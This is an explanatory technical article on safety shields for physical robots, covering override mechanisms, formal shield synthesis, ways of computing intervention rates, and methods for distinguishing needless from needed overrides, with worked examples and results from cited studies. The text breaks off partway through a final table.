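# Measuring over-blocking and intervention rates of safety shields on physical robots

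## What does a shield do to a robot's actions, and when does it block too much?

A safety shield is a program that checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces the ones it classes as unsafe. It sits between the motors and the robot's policy, which is the learned controller that decides what to do next. Engineers add a shield because training alone doesn't guarantee safety. A policy that has learned to deliver parcels can behave well on a thousand trips and still drive into somebody on the next. The shield is separate and usually much simpler software, so its designers can often prove properties of it that nobody can prove of a neural network.

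Control engineers call a shield a safety filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took the word "shield" from computer science research on reactive systems and applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial, error and reward.

A shield can fail by letting an unsafe action through or by blocking safe ones. Blocking safe actions does no visible damage, but the robot slows down, takes detours or abandons its task. Researchers usually report how often a shield steps in as an intervention rate, a share of decisions, episodes or running time. That rate alone doesn't show whether the shield blocks too much. Judging that requires knowing what the shield does at each step and what the robot could safely have done without it.

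### One decision, step by step

Picture a delivery robot rolling down a hospital corridor towards a doorway. It must not enter the doorway while a person is in it. Ten times a second it reads its sensors and forms an estimate $s$ of the situation: its own position and speed, and whether someone is standing in the doorway. The policy proposes an action $a$, say "carry on at 1 m/s". The shield then computes a check $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if it can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the motors receive

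$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\psi(s)$ is a substitute action. A step at which the executed action differs from the proposed one because of the shield is an override.

The shield has to check further ahead than the next tenth of a second. A robot moving at 1 m/s cannot stop instantly, so the shield must confirm that the robot could still stop before the doorway after taking the action. Some shields do this by looking up a precomputed safety score for the robot's state, while others simulate the robot's motion forward. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that every shield relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a fallback strategy that could take over.

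"Action" can mean different things on different robots. The shield in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) changes only the walking command (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) on a Unitree G1 humanoid. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) uses the same type of robot, but puts one filter on the reference motion that goes into the policy and another on the joint commands that come out.

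### What the robot does instead

The bluntest override is replacement, in which the shield discards the policy's proposed action and either executes a backup action, such as braking, or hands over to a recovery controller. The backup may have nothing to do with the action the policy proposed. Krasowski and colleagues note that when a scene changes too fast for the shield to compute all the safe actions, a ready-made failsafe controller is the only feasible choice.

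Projection is gentler: the shield searches for the permitted action nearest to the proposal. Many projecting shields use a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is positive or zero on the states the shield accepts, and require that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If $h$ is the distance to an occupied doorway in metres, the robot responds instantly to speed commands, and $\alpha(h)=h$ per second, then the top speed is 0.8 m/s at 0.8 m and 0.3 m/s at 0.3 m. A policy that keeps asking for 1 m/s gets a long run of overrides, which start small and grow as the robot nears the doorway: the shield takes off 0.2 m/s at 0.8 m and 0.7 m/s at 0.3 m. The distance between what it asked for and what the robot did is the correction size.

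A shield can also act before the policy chooses, by removing forbidden actions from the available options. The policy then never proposes a forbidden action, so there are no forbidden proposals to log. Alshiekh and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the policy submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sharp switch between the policy's action and a safe one with a weighted mix of the two, in which the safe action's weight rises with risk. Cao, Zhao and colleagues ran this controller in simulation and on a physical cart-pole.

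A shield can also make the robot hold still, which is the obvious backup action for a wheeled robot. A hold is an unbroken period in which the shield keeps the robot from moving on. A robot can satisfy a rule like the doorway rule indefinitely by holding still.

### From a written rule to a shield

A shield needs its rule in a form that a computer can check. Alshiekh and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements: G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Let $p$ stand for "a person is in the doorway" and $d$ for "the robot is in the doorway". The delivery robot's rule becomes

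$$G\big((p \land \lnot d) \rightarrow X\,\lnot d\big).$$

In words: whenever a person is in the doorway and the robot is outside it, the robot is still outside one step later.

A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads events one step at a time and keeps track of the rule. Three states are enough here. The automaton starts in "free" and moves to "barred" when a person is in the doorway and the robot is outside. It returns to "free" when the person leaves. If the robot enters the doorway while the automaton is in "barred", the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there.

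Information about the robot's brakes comes from a model of the robot, not from the automaton, and this model can be very coarse. For example, it might divide the corridor into cells, with a moving robot rolling into the next cell before it halts when it receives the command "stop". The automaton and the model together define a game on a finite board. At each step, the environment chooses whether a person is in the doorway, and the robot picks "drive" or "stop". The robot loses if the automaton reaches "broken".

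*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to solve such a game by working backwards from the states in which the robot has lost. If a robot is still rolling in the last cell before the doorway, both "drive" and "stop" carry it through, so it will lose if someone steps in. That state is dangerous even though nothing has gone wrong yet. One cell further back, "drive" takes a rolling robot into the dangerous state, while "stop" brings it to a halt in the last cell, where it can wait. The computation repeats until it finds no new dangerous states. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the robot can keep the rule forever, whatever people do. The finished shield allows an action only if every next state it could lead to is in that region.

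So this shield overrides "drive" whenever the robot is rolling two cells from the doorway, whether or not a person is there. Given those brakes, the override is right, and an early override is not evidence that a shield blocks too much. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a similar case with a 100-litre water tank. Its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, and up to 2 litres can flow in each second, so their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93.

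They also prove that a shield built this way interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the model. It blocks an action if any environment consistent with the model, however unlikely, could force a violation. Suppose the hospital tightens the rule so that the doorway must be empty when the robot arrives. If the model allows a person to appear at any step, no entry is guaranteed to be safe, so even the least-interfering shield always blocks the robot from entering.

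The usual remedy is to put probabilities into the model and tolerate some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) blocked an action only if it was too risky compared with the safest one available. Könighofer and colleagues later tested absolute risk limits of 0, 3 and 5 per cent over 20 steps on a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. Under the zero limit, the drone learned to fly the long way round a building and earned a lower reward than under the other two limits, where it flew through the gap between the buildings.

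### Too much, compared with what?

Hsu and colleagues supply the reference point. Their maximal safe set, $\Omega^*$, contains every state from which some controller could keep the robot out of failure forever. It excludes failure states, in which the robot has broken the rule, and states from which failure has become unavoidable, such as moving at full speed 20 cm from an occupied doorway. A perfect shield allows every action that keeps the next state inside $\Omega^*$ and overrides only the rest.

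For the physical robot, an override is needless if the proposed action would have left the robot inside its true $\Omega^*$. Permissiveness is how much of that truly safe behaviour a shield allows. A shield over-blocks when its needless overrides are frequent or long enough to matter for the task. This is partly a judgement about the task, since 0.2 seconds of needless override doesn't matter on a parcel run.

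Nobody can compute $\Omega^*$ for most real robots. According to Hsu and colleagues, the exact numerical method handles at most six continuous state variables, and a humanoid has far more. Practical shields therefore use a smaller set that can be verified. Krasowski and colleagues write the consequence as $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) \subseteq \mathbb{A}_s(s)$, meaning that the provably safe actions are a subset of the safe ones. A sound check may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as its model covers everything the real system can do.

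Part of the gap comes from what the shield checks. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that many shields test whether a particular backup manoeuvre would work, when what matters is whether the policy's own course would stay safe. Suppose the delivery robot is about to turn into a side corridor just before the doorway. If it took one more step and then braked in a straight line, it would stop in the doorway, so a shield that tests only that manoeuvre overrides a harmless turn. A shield that also tests finishing the turn and then braking allows it. Kim and colleagues prove that searching over later times for switching to the backup never shrinks the set of states in which the policy runs undisturbed, and they illustrate the gain in simulation.

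A shield may block an action as "unsafe" because of physics, a pessimistic model or a deliberate margin. In a made-up example, a robot drives at 1 m/s towards an occupied doorway, and its brakes can stop it within 0.5 m. Continuing for another 0.1 s is actually unsafe only once the robot is within 0.6 m of the doorway. If the shield's model assumes weaker brakes and a stopping distance of 1 m, the shield overrides at 1.1 m. If the designer then adds 0.3 m to avoid startling people, it overrides at 1.4 m. The log shows "override" in all three ranges, but the shield blocks from 1.4 to 1.1 m because of the added margin, from 1.1 to 0.6 m because of the pessimistic model, and below 0.6 m because the robot could not stop in time if it carried on.

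The definition above counts every override beyond 0.6 m as needless, including the ones the designer wanted. This is a little too strict about margins, which protect against unmeasured errors. In the hardware trials of *ORN-CBF* (2025), with a small ground robot among randomly placed obstacles, the computed safety value sometimes fell below zero because of model mismatch and sensor noise, but a small buffer zone still prevented collisions. The pessimistic brake model is harder to justify, because measuring the brakes would remove that part of the blocking without reducing safety.

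A "needless" block has a single clear meaning only for rules that allow no violations at all. For rules that tolerate some risk, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive. Their counterexample can be recast roughly as a robot that is sent into a left or right corridor with equal odds, under a rule that allows a 50 per cent chance of an accident. Each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in an accident. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts obeys the rule, but a policy that takes both breaks it. The shield observes only which corridor the robot is in, so to rule out the policy that takes both, it must block a shortcut that one of the obedient policies uses.

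### What changes on a physical robot

In simulation, a shield typically gets exact positions, instant messages and a robot that matches its model. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists delays and lost data packets among the things simulators mostly leave out. It adds that engineers often install safety mechanisms such as virtual walls only on the real machine, so the physical robot may have restrictions that the simulated version lacks.

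Each of these differences tends to reduce the range of actions a careful shield allows. If the designers widen the model to cover worn brakes and wet floors, fewer actions are safe under every condition it covers. Delay has a similar effect. If the robot's picture of the doorway is 0.3 seconds old, the robot may be 0.3 m closer than the shield's data indicate, so the override in the example moves out from 1.4 to 1.7 m. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) treats delay as a game in which the robot must commit to its actions several steps ahead. Any state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one, so increasing the delay can shrink the winning region but never expand it. A later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), scores each state by the longest delay under which it still counts as safe.

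When sensing is noisy, a shield can act on the single most likely state or on a set of states that might be the true one. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares shields of both types on a simulated aircraft-taxiing task. If the robot's sensors place a person just beside the doorway, give or take 30 cm, the set includes "in the doorway", and a shield that must allow for every state in the set has to block. With a large enough set, the shield may block every action, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes such cases as "stuck states".

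*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports that holds occurred on the physical robot but never in the simulation study, and that a different standing position more than tripled the intervention ratio on hardware. The paper lists estimated geometry, a measured pose that lagged behind the commanded one, and variation in how the operator moved as possible reasons for the holds. The simulation and hardware studies used different tasks, though, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to hardware alone.

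The same errors can also make a shield too lax. Morton and colleagues had a humanoid make a fast chopping motion towards a table. In simulation, filtering only the joint commands was the least conservative set-up that kept the hand off the table. On the real robot, the hand still crossed the limit slightly with this set-up, mostly when it moved fast, and they needed both filters to enforce the limit reliably. The test covered only one motion, but the mechanism is general. A shield tuned right to the limit in a perfect simulator has no margin for unmodelled friction. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns of a related case where a policy succeeds at its task as often as before, but the interventions come too late on real hardware.

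Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. If a trolley hides the person in the doorway, the state estimate will be "empty", the check will return 1, and the robot will drive in with no override logged.

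## What exactly does an intervention rate count?

A shield's log has one line per decision, with the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed. An intervention rate summarizes that log as a single number. There are several ways to calculate it, and depending on the method, the same log can give 5% or 100%.

### Adding up one log

Number the episodes $i=1,\dots,N$ and let episode $i$ have $T_i$ steps, each lasting $\Delta t$. Write $o_{i,t}=1$ if step $t$ of episode $i$ contains an override and $o_{i,t}=0$ if it doesn't. The correction size is

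$$c_{i,t}=\lVert a_{\text{executed}}-a_{\text{proposed}}\rVert ,$$

which is zero at every step without an override.

The plainest rate is the share of control steps with an override:

$$R_{\text{step}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t o_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

The episode rate is the share of episodes with at least one override, however short:

$$R_{\text{episode}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_t o_{i,t}.$$

An override event is an unbroken run of overridden steps. It begins wherever an overridden step follows one without an override, so with $o_{i,0}=0$ and a total running time of $H$ hours, the number of events per hour is

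$$R_{\text{event}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_i\sum_t o_{i,t}\,(1-o_{i,t-1}).$$

Time under override is $\sum_i\sum_t o_{i,t}\,\Delta t$. Dividing it by the running time gives the step rate if all steps have the same duration.

Correction sizes can be averaged or summed. The cumulative size is $C=\sum_i\sum_t c_{i,t}$. Dividing $C$ by the total number of steps gives the mean correction per step, and dividing it by the number of overridden steps gives the mean correction per override. When a paper reports only a "mean correction", the figure could be either one, and the two differ by a factor of 20 if 5% of steps are overridden.

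Suppose the hospital delivery robot runs ten episodes of 600 steps at 10 Hz, ten minutes in all, and the shield overrides 300 steps. In case A, the shield holds the robot still for 30 seconds in a single episode while the policy continues to command 1 m/s. In case B, the shield overrides 30 isolated steps in each episode, reducing the speed by 0.05 m/s each time.

| Measure | Case A: one long hold | Case B: scattered trims |
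|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 5% | 5% |
| Time under override | 30 s | 30 s |
| Share of episodes | 10% | 100% |
| Override events | 1 | 300 |
| Events per hour | 6 | 1,800 |
| Longest event | 30 s | 0.1 s |
| Mean correction per override | 1 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Mean correction per step | 0.05 m/s | 0.0025 m/s |
| Distance lost to corrections | 30 m | 1.5 m |

The step rate and the time under override cannot tell the two cases apart. The episode rate and the event count do separate them, but they make case B look far worse, although nobody in the corridor would notice a robot that now and then rolls 5% slower for a tenth of a second. Only the longest event and the correction sizes pick out the robot that stood still for half a minute. (The distance lost is the cumulative size multiplied by $\Delta t$, which works here because the action is a speed.)

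Brief gaps in an intervention can inflate an event count. If the shield in case A lets one action through every second, perhaps because a sensor reading flickers, the single event becomes 30 events, even though the robot has still hardly moved. Anyone who counts events should therefore set and state a rule for merging nearby ones, such as "ignore gaps under half a second".

### Divided by what?

The same 300 overrides can also give different percentages, depending on which steps are counted. If the robot spends 5,000 of its 6,000 steps in open corridor, where the doorway rule doesn't apply, and 1,000 near a doorway, the overrides make up 5% of all steps and 30% of the steps near a doorway. The 30% is more useful for comparing two routes because it doesn't fall when a route has more open corridor, while the 5% is closer to what the hospital experiences. Comparing one shield's 5% with another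 shield's 30% is misleading when the two percentages count different steps.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* reports intervention rates of 8.45% at one standing position and 26.78% at another, both as shares of "eligible cycles". A separate breakdown covers only the cycles in which the filter had a candidate command to send and excludes those with no candidate, in which the arm held still.

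Averaging over episodes changes the figure too. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* defines a general intervention rate that takes the share of steps within each episode and then averages the shares. In the symbols used above, that is

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\sum_t o_{i,t}}{T_i},$$

with $o_{i,t}=1$ now marking any active intervention. If all episodes are equally long, the result equals $R_{\text{step}}$. But a shield that holds a robot also makes that episode longer. Take nine deliveries of 20 seconds without an override and one of 180 seconds that includes a 160-second hold. Pooling all the steps gives 44%, while averaging the ten episodes gives 9%.

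The interventions in that formula include stopping and asking a person for help, so the rate counts more than shield overrides. The survey also warns that the rate depends heavily on calibration and on the threshold at which the monitor reacts. It recommends publishing the detector's specification and calibration data with the rate.

Some rates leave out whole episodes. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024), on a safety filter for four-legged robots, reports the average rate of filter activation across successful runs only, excluding those that end in a collision or a 60-second timeout. One reason to exclude crashed runs is that they stop early, which makes their rates hard to compare with the rest. But counting only successes also excludes timeouts, the runs that an overcautious shield would have hindered most. If the hold in case A makes that delivery time out, the remaining nine episodes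 contain no overrides and the published rate is 0%, while case B, where every delivery succeeds, still gets 5%.

An intervention rate can also measure how often a person intervenes. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for training a robot arm with human help, and its human intervention rate counts the steps that a person controls. It also reports the share of running time under each controller, which covers the learned policy and two forms of assistance. A falling human intervention rate means less work for the operator, but an automatic helper may have taken over that work, and only the time shares would show this.

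An intervention rate also depends on what counts as one decision. A modern robot usually has a slow policy on top of a fast motor controller. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) put a safety filter on a Franka arm driven by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model runs at 15 Hz and the low-level controller at 1,000 Hz. Such models often predict a chunk of several actions at once and carry out some of them before processing new images. Huang and colleagues report collisions, progress and success but no intervention rate, which could be counted in several ways. For example, if a policy issues 15 actions per second in chunks of five and a shield changes one action in a given second, it changes 7% of the actions and 33% of the chunks. If the shield instead sits in the 1,000 Hz loop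 and steps in for 10 milliseconds of that second, it changes 1% of the control cycles.

In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) use a filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2. The filter revises the planned footholds at 3 Hz, and the walking policy turns footholds into joint targets at 50 Hz, so one minute of walking contains 180 planning steps and 3,000 policy steps. Because the filter never changes the joint targets, the "proposed action" in its log has to be a set of footholds, and the size of a correction is a distance on the floor. They measure it as the cumulative deviation between the original and the filtered foothold plan. They count unsafe plans per planning step but physical contacts with obstacles per timestep. Thirty unsafe plans in a minute would therefore be a rate of 17%, while thirty contacts would be a rate of 1% if the timesteps are policy steps.

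### When the shield changes every action a little

All these rates assume that a step either has an override or doesn't. For some shields that question has no useful answer.

Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a second neural network to keep a 16-joint robot hand from dropping things. At every step it adds a correction $\delta$ to the policy's action. A neural network almost never outputs exactly zero, so the share of overridden steps would be close to 100% whether the corrections were tiny or drastic. Chuang and colleagues report a size instead, the root mean square of the corrections, which came to between 6.6% and 15.4% of the action limit on the real hand. For an action with $n$ components over $T$ steps, a root-mean-square correction is

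$$c_{\text{RMS}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}.$$

Dividing by $n$ keeps a hand with 16 joints from scoring higher than a gripper with two just because it has more joints. Expressing the result as a percentage of the limit removes the units, which helps when one component is a speed and another is a turning rate. The same figure can be calculated for shields that switch or project, so Chuang and colleagues could also use it in simulation to compare their filter with those shields.

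Even here, the count depends on where in the software the comparison takes place. The hand's controller smooths the policy's output and then ignores any component whose smoothed value is below 0.1, so that small outputs don't make the fingers drift. A correction of 0.05 to a joint that was meant to stay still changes the logged action but may not affect the motor.

Shields that plan ahead can have the same property. A classic one minimises the deviation from the proposed action and treats "stay at least this far from obstacles" as a hard limit, so far from any obstacle the proposal goes through untouched. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hard limit with a penalty that grows as the distance shrinks:

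$$\lVert a_{\text{proposed}}-a\rVert^2_{R_0}+\dots+\sum_{\text{obstacles}}\frac{\omega}{\text{distance}}.$$

Here $R_0$ weights the deviation and $\omega$ weights the obstacles. The dots stand for a term that keeps later commands small. The obstacle penalty never reaches zero, so even an obstacle across the room changes the command. In a simplified version with one obstacle, one time step of 0.1 s and both weights set to 1, a 1 m/s command becomes 0.994 m/s when the obstacle is 3 m ahead and 0.73 m/s when it is 0.5 m ahead. A strict log records an override in both cases.

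One fix is to count only corrections above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 m/s, the count excludes the correction at 3 m and still includes the one at 0.5 m. This is reasonable, but the rate then depends on the analyst's choice of threshold, so reports should state the threshold next to the rate. It is safer to give the correction sizes as well.

The blended controller of Cao and colleagues needs one more step. It executes $(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$, and a learned sharpness parameter $p$ sets how fast $\lambda$ climbs from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary:

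$$\lambda=\frac{e^{\,p(1-m)}-1}{e^{\,p}-1},$$

where $m$ is the remaining safety margin on a scale from 1 down to 0. Halfway to the boundary, $p=1$ gives the safe action a weight of 38%, and $p=5$ gives it 8%. An override count would treat these two controllers as identical. The weight $\lambda$ does tell them apart, and Cao and colleagues plot it beside the intervention rate of a shield that switches abruptly. It still isn't a correction size. Subtracting the proposed action from the executed one gives

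$$c=\lambda\,\lVert a_{\text{safe}}-a\rVert ,$$

so a large $\lambda$ changes nothing when the policy already wants to do the safe thing.

### Effort over a whole trajectory

Most projecting shields make each correction as small as possible at that moment, but the corrections can still add up to a large total. If a robot drives straight at a pillar and the shield first corrects it at the last permitted moment, that correction has to be large.

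Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, built a shield that tries to minimise the total instead. They define intervention effort as the sum of squared corrections over a run of $N$ steps:

$$J_N=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\lVert u_k-\kappa(x_k)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the executed command, and $\kappa(x_k)$ is the command the original controller proposes in that state. The controller $\kappa$ is a fixed formula that steers towards a goal, not a learned policy.

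To weigh the future, the shield needs an estimate of how much correcting still lies ahead. Autenrieb and colleagues had an offline solver compute low-effort safe trajectories from many states, and trained a small neural network $W$ to predict the remaining effort from the state alone. At each step the shield can then work out, for any command $u$,

$$r=\lVert u-\kappa(x_k)\rVert^2+W(x_{k+1})-W(x_k).$$

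This is the effort spent now plus the change in the effort still to come. If $W$ were exact, the best command would give $r=0$ and every worse one a positive $r$. The shield picks the command that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert u-\kappa(x_k)\rVert^2+10\,\max(0,r)^2,$$

but only among commands that satisfy the usual control barrier condition. A bad estimate $W$ can therefore waste effort, but it cannot make the shield accept a command that the barrier condition forbids.

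The test simulated a quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles to a goal in 90 steps of 0.15 s. In one run, it started from rest 14 m from the goal. The controller's first command satisfied the barrier condition, so a conventional shield would pass it unchanged. Passing it took no immediate effort but gave an $r$ of 2.04, because the command set the quadrotor on a course that would need heavy correction later. The new shield used 0.72 units of effort to change the command, which lowered the predicted future effort by 0.70 and brought $r$ down to 0.014. In the formula above, passing the command scores about 41.6 and correcting it about 0.36. Over the whole flight, the conventional shield used 218.0 units of effort and the new one 93.6, while the best trajectory that the offline search found needed 74.4. The quadrotor's smallest distance from an obstacle also increased from 6 cm with the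 conventional shield to 22 cm with the new one.

Across 100 starting conditions not used in training or tuning, mean effort fell by 49.5%, from 200.5 to 101.3. It fell in all 100 cases, and two more networks trained from different random starting weights reduced mean effort by 50.6% and 49.2%. With both shields, every flight was safe and reached the goal. A shield that plans 15 steps ahead at every moment had an even lower mean of 83.8, but took about 25 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.3.

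There is also a bound that anyone can check after a flight. At each step, $r$ is at most its own positive part, $\max(0,r)$. Summing over the flight, the $W$ terms cancel in pairs and leave

$$J_N\le W(x_0)-W(x_N)+\sum_k\max(0,r_k).$$

For the flight described above, the right-hand side is 89.7 − 0 + 10.95, or about 100.7. This is above the shield's actual total of 93.6 units and far below the conventional shield's 218.0. The bound holds for any network, but it is loose when the network is poor.

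These results come from simulation, with a simplified quadrotor that follows its acceleration commands perfectly. The two obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the 100 cases test new starting points but not new obstacle layouts. The network also predicts effort for only one controller, so updating a learned policy would require a new $W$. There is no evidence yet of how well the method works on a physical robot.

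Overrides can become more frequent even when the effort halves. Autenrieb and colleagues give no override counts, but in the first step of the flight described above, the conventional shield doesn't override the command and the new one does. In an invented run of 20 steps towards a pillar, a conventional shield passes 16 commands and then makes four corrections of size 3, while a far-sighted one starts early and makes 14 corrections of size 1. The intervention rate rises from 20% to 70%, while the squared effort falls from 36 to 14. The unsquared sum rises slightly, from 12 to 14. Squaring gives one large correction more weight than several small ones with the same total, which suits a robot that handles sudden swerves badly. It also makes a figure for cumulative correction hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the sizes were squared.

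An early correction can also count as a needless override even when it is useful. In the simulated flight, the conventional shield passed the first command and still kept the quadrotor safe to the end, so the command was safe and the new shield's correction of it was needless by the strict definition. Yet that correction helped to avoid larger ones later in the flight.

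## How can a needless override be told from a needed one?

When a shield overrides an action, the robot never carries that action out, so nobody sees what would have happened. If the delivery robot brakes 1.2 m from an occupied doorway, its log holds the proposed and executed speeds, but not whether the proposed speed would have ended in a collision. When the worst outcome is a dropped cup, engineers can find out by letting the shield record its decisions without acting on them, but this is too dangerous when a person is standing in the doorway.

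Counting overrides doesn't show which ones were needed. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* cautions that its two intervention rates measure only how often the filter acts, because the robot's position, its targets and its time near the boundary all differed between the set-ups.

### Two error rates

Suppose somebody did know the truth about every proposal. Each one would then fall into one of four cells:

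| | Shield passes it | Shield overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe proposal | Correct pass | Needless override |
| Unsafe proposal | Missed hazard | Needed override |

Two different shares measure needless blocking:

$$\text{share of safe actions blocked}=\frac{\text{needless overrides}}{\text{safe proposals}}$$

$$\text{share of overrides that are needless}=\frac{\text{needless overrides}}{\text{all overrides}}$$

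The false positive rate is the share of safe actions that a shield blocks, and the false discovery rate is the share of blocked actions that were safe. The two can differ widely. If a shield blocks 99% of unsafe actions and 3% of safe ones, and receives 10,000 proposals from a careful policy and 10,000 from a clumsy one, its false positive rate is 3% for both. Its false discovery rate is higher for the careful policy, which proposes fewer unsafe actions.

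| | Careful policy (1% unsafe) | Clumsy policy (10% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Needed overrides | 99 | 990 |
| Safe proposals | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Needless overrides | 297 | 270 |
| Share of proposals overridden | 3.96% | 12.6% |
| Share of overrides that are needless | 75% | 21% |

The shield is the same in both columns. With the clumsy policy it steps in three times as often and looks well aimed. With the careful policy, three overrides in four are needless, although the number of needless overrides has hardly changed. Retraining a policy to be safer can therefore make its shield look worse. In general, if a fraction $u$ of proposals is unsafe, and the shield catches a fraction $c$ of those and blocks a fraction $b$ of the safe ones, then

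$$\text{needless share}=\frac{(1-u)\,b}{u\,c+(1-u)\,b}.$$

The share of safe actions blocked, $b$, is the steadier measure, but it also depends on the policy. A policy that often passes close to obstacles proposes more borderline actions, and a shield with a wide margin blocks more of them.

The share of a monitor's interventions that are needless depends on how often the robot would otherwise fail. Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, built a monitor that predicts whether a grasp will fail and, if so, aborts it before the gripper closes. They tested it on a two-armed robot, with 50 live attempts per task. Their published rates imply that 22 of the 50 box grasps were bad and 28 good, and that the monitor flagged all 22 bad ones and 7 good ones. So it flagged 25% of good grasps, and 24% of its flags were false. If only 5% of grasps were bad, instead of 44%, and the monitor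 still flagged every bad grasp and 25% of good ones, 83% of its flags would be false.

### Trials with the hazard taken away

On a physical robot, the simplest way to identify needless overrides is to run a control trial with no hazard present. Every override in that trial is needless, so nobody has to judge individual actions.

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such controls on a UR7e industrial robot arm. Their policy is a world-action model, a neural network that proposes 16 commands at a time and generates a rough picture of how the scene will look afterwards. A small separate network called Safe-Guard scores the risk from the camera views, the arm's state, the commands and the predicted scene. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm makes a short retreat and the policy tries again. Otherwise the arm carries out the first eight commands.

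The experiment included three hazards: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the table edge, and an approach lowered by 3 cm so that the gripper would hit the table. Each had 20 hazard layouts and 20 control layouts. A toppled bottle, a fallen cup or a table contact above 15 newtons counted as a hazard, and a control layout with at least one rejection counted as a false alarm. Two observers who didn't know which method was running judged the hazards from video and the force log, and agreed 98% of the time.

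The comparison covered seven conditions. The depth check sweeps the gripper's shape along the planned path through a depth camera's image of the scene, with a 1.5 cm margin. The ContactGuard-style monitor adapts the grasp monitor above. Three conditions are variants of Safe-Guard: one without the imagined frames, one trained only on 196 short recordings from the real arm, and one trained only in simulation. The numbers in brackets are for the bottle, the cup and the lowered approach, in that order.

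| Method | Hazards in 60 hazard layouts | False alarms in 60 controls | Hazard layouts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 43 (14, 15, 14) | – | 18 (6, 5, 7) |
| Depth check | 19 (6, 8, 5) | 9 (3, 4, 2) | not reported |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 11 (4, 5, 2) | 5 (2, 2, 1) | not reported |
| Safe-Guard, no imagined frames | 13 (5, 5, 3) | 4 (2, 1, 1) | not reported |
| Safe-Guard, real data only | 23 (7, 9, 7) | 12 (4, 5, 3) | not reported |
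| Safe-Guard, simulation only | 25 (9, 10, 6) | 7 (2, 2, 3) | not reported |
| Safe-Guard | 6 (2, 3, 1) | 3 (1, 1, 1) | 44 (15, 14, 15) |

Safe-Guard raised a false alarm in 5% of the controls and the depth check in 15%. Safe-Guard also let fewer hazards through, so its low false-alarm count didn't come just from blocking less. The version trained only on real data did badly on both measures, which shows that a shield can be both overcautious and lax. There were too few trials to rank the methods by smaller differences, such as 3 false alarms against 4 or 5.

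Completions rose from 18 to 44 with Safe-Guard, presumably because toppling a bottle or pushing a cup off the table also tends to spoil the task. Of the 16 hazard layouts left unfinished, at most six had a hazard, so at least ten runs failed without one. The published counts don't show whether needless retreats or the policy's own mistakes caused those failures.

Because the controls remove the bottle, they can't reveal a shield that retreats whenever a bottle is anywhere nearby. A harder control would leave the bottle on the table but well clear of the arm's path. In the hazard layouts, Safe-Guard retreated an average of 1.9 times per trial, and Shan and colleagues didn't sort these retreats into needed and needless. They also ran 200 trials of five everyday tasks, such as stacking cups and putting rings on a peg. Safe-Guard retreated 0.4 times per trial there, or about 80 times in all,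 and these retreats weren't sorted either. The arm completed 148 of these everyday trials with Safe-Guard on and 151 with it off.

### Replaying what the shield stopped

In a simulator, the experimenter can save the exact state before each decision, return to it later and carry out the action that the shield stopped. Shan and colleagues did this for every chunk proposed in 400 simulated trials of four two-armed tasks. They counted a chunk as hazardous if its replay produced an event, such as a collision or a dropped object, that didn't happen when the robot held still instead. Filling in the four cells from their figures gives:

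| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Safe chunks | 9,238 | 520 |
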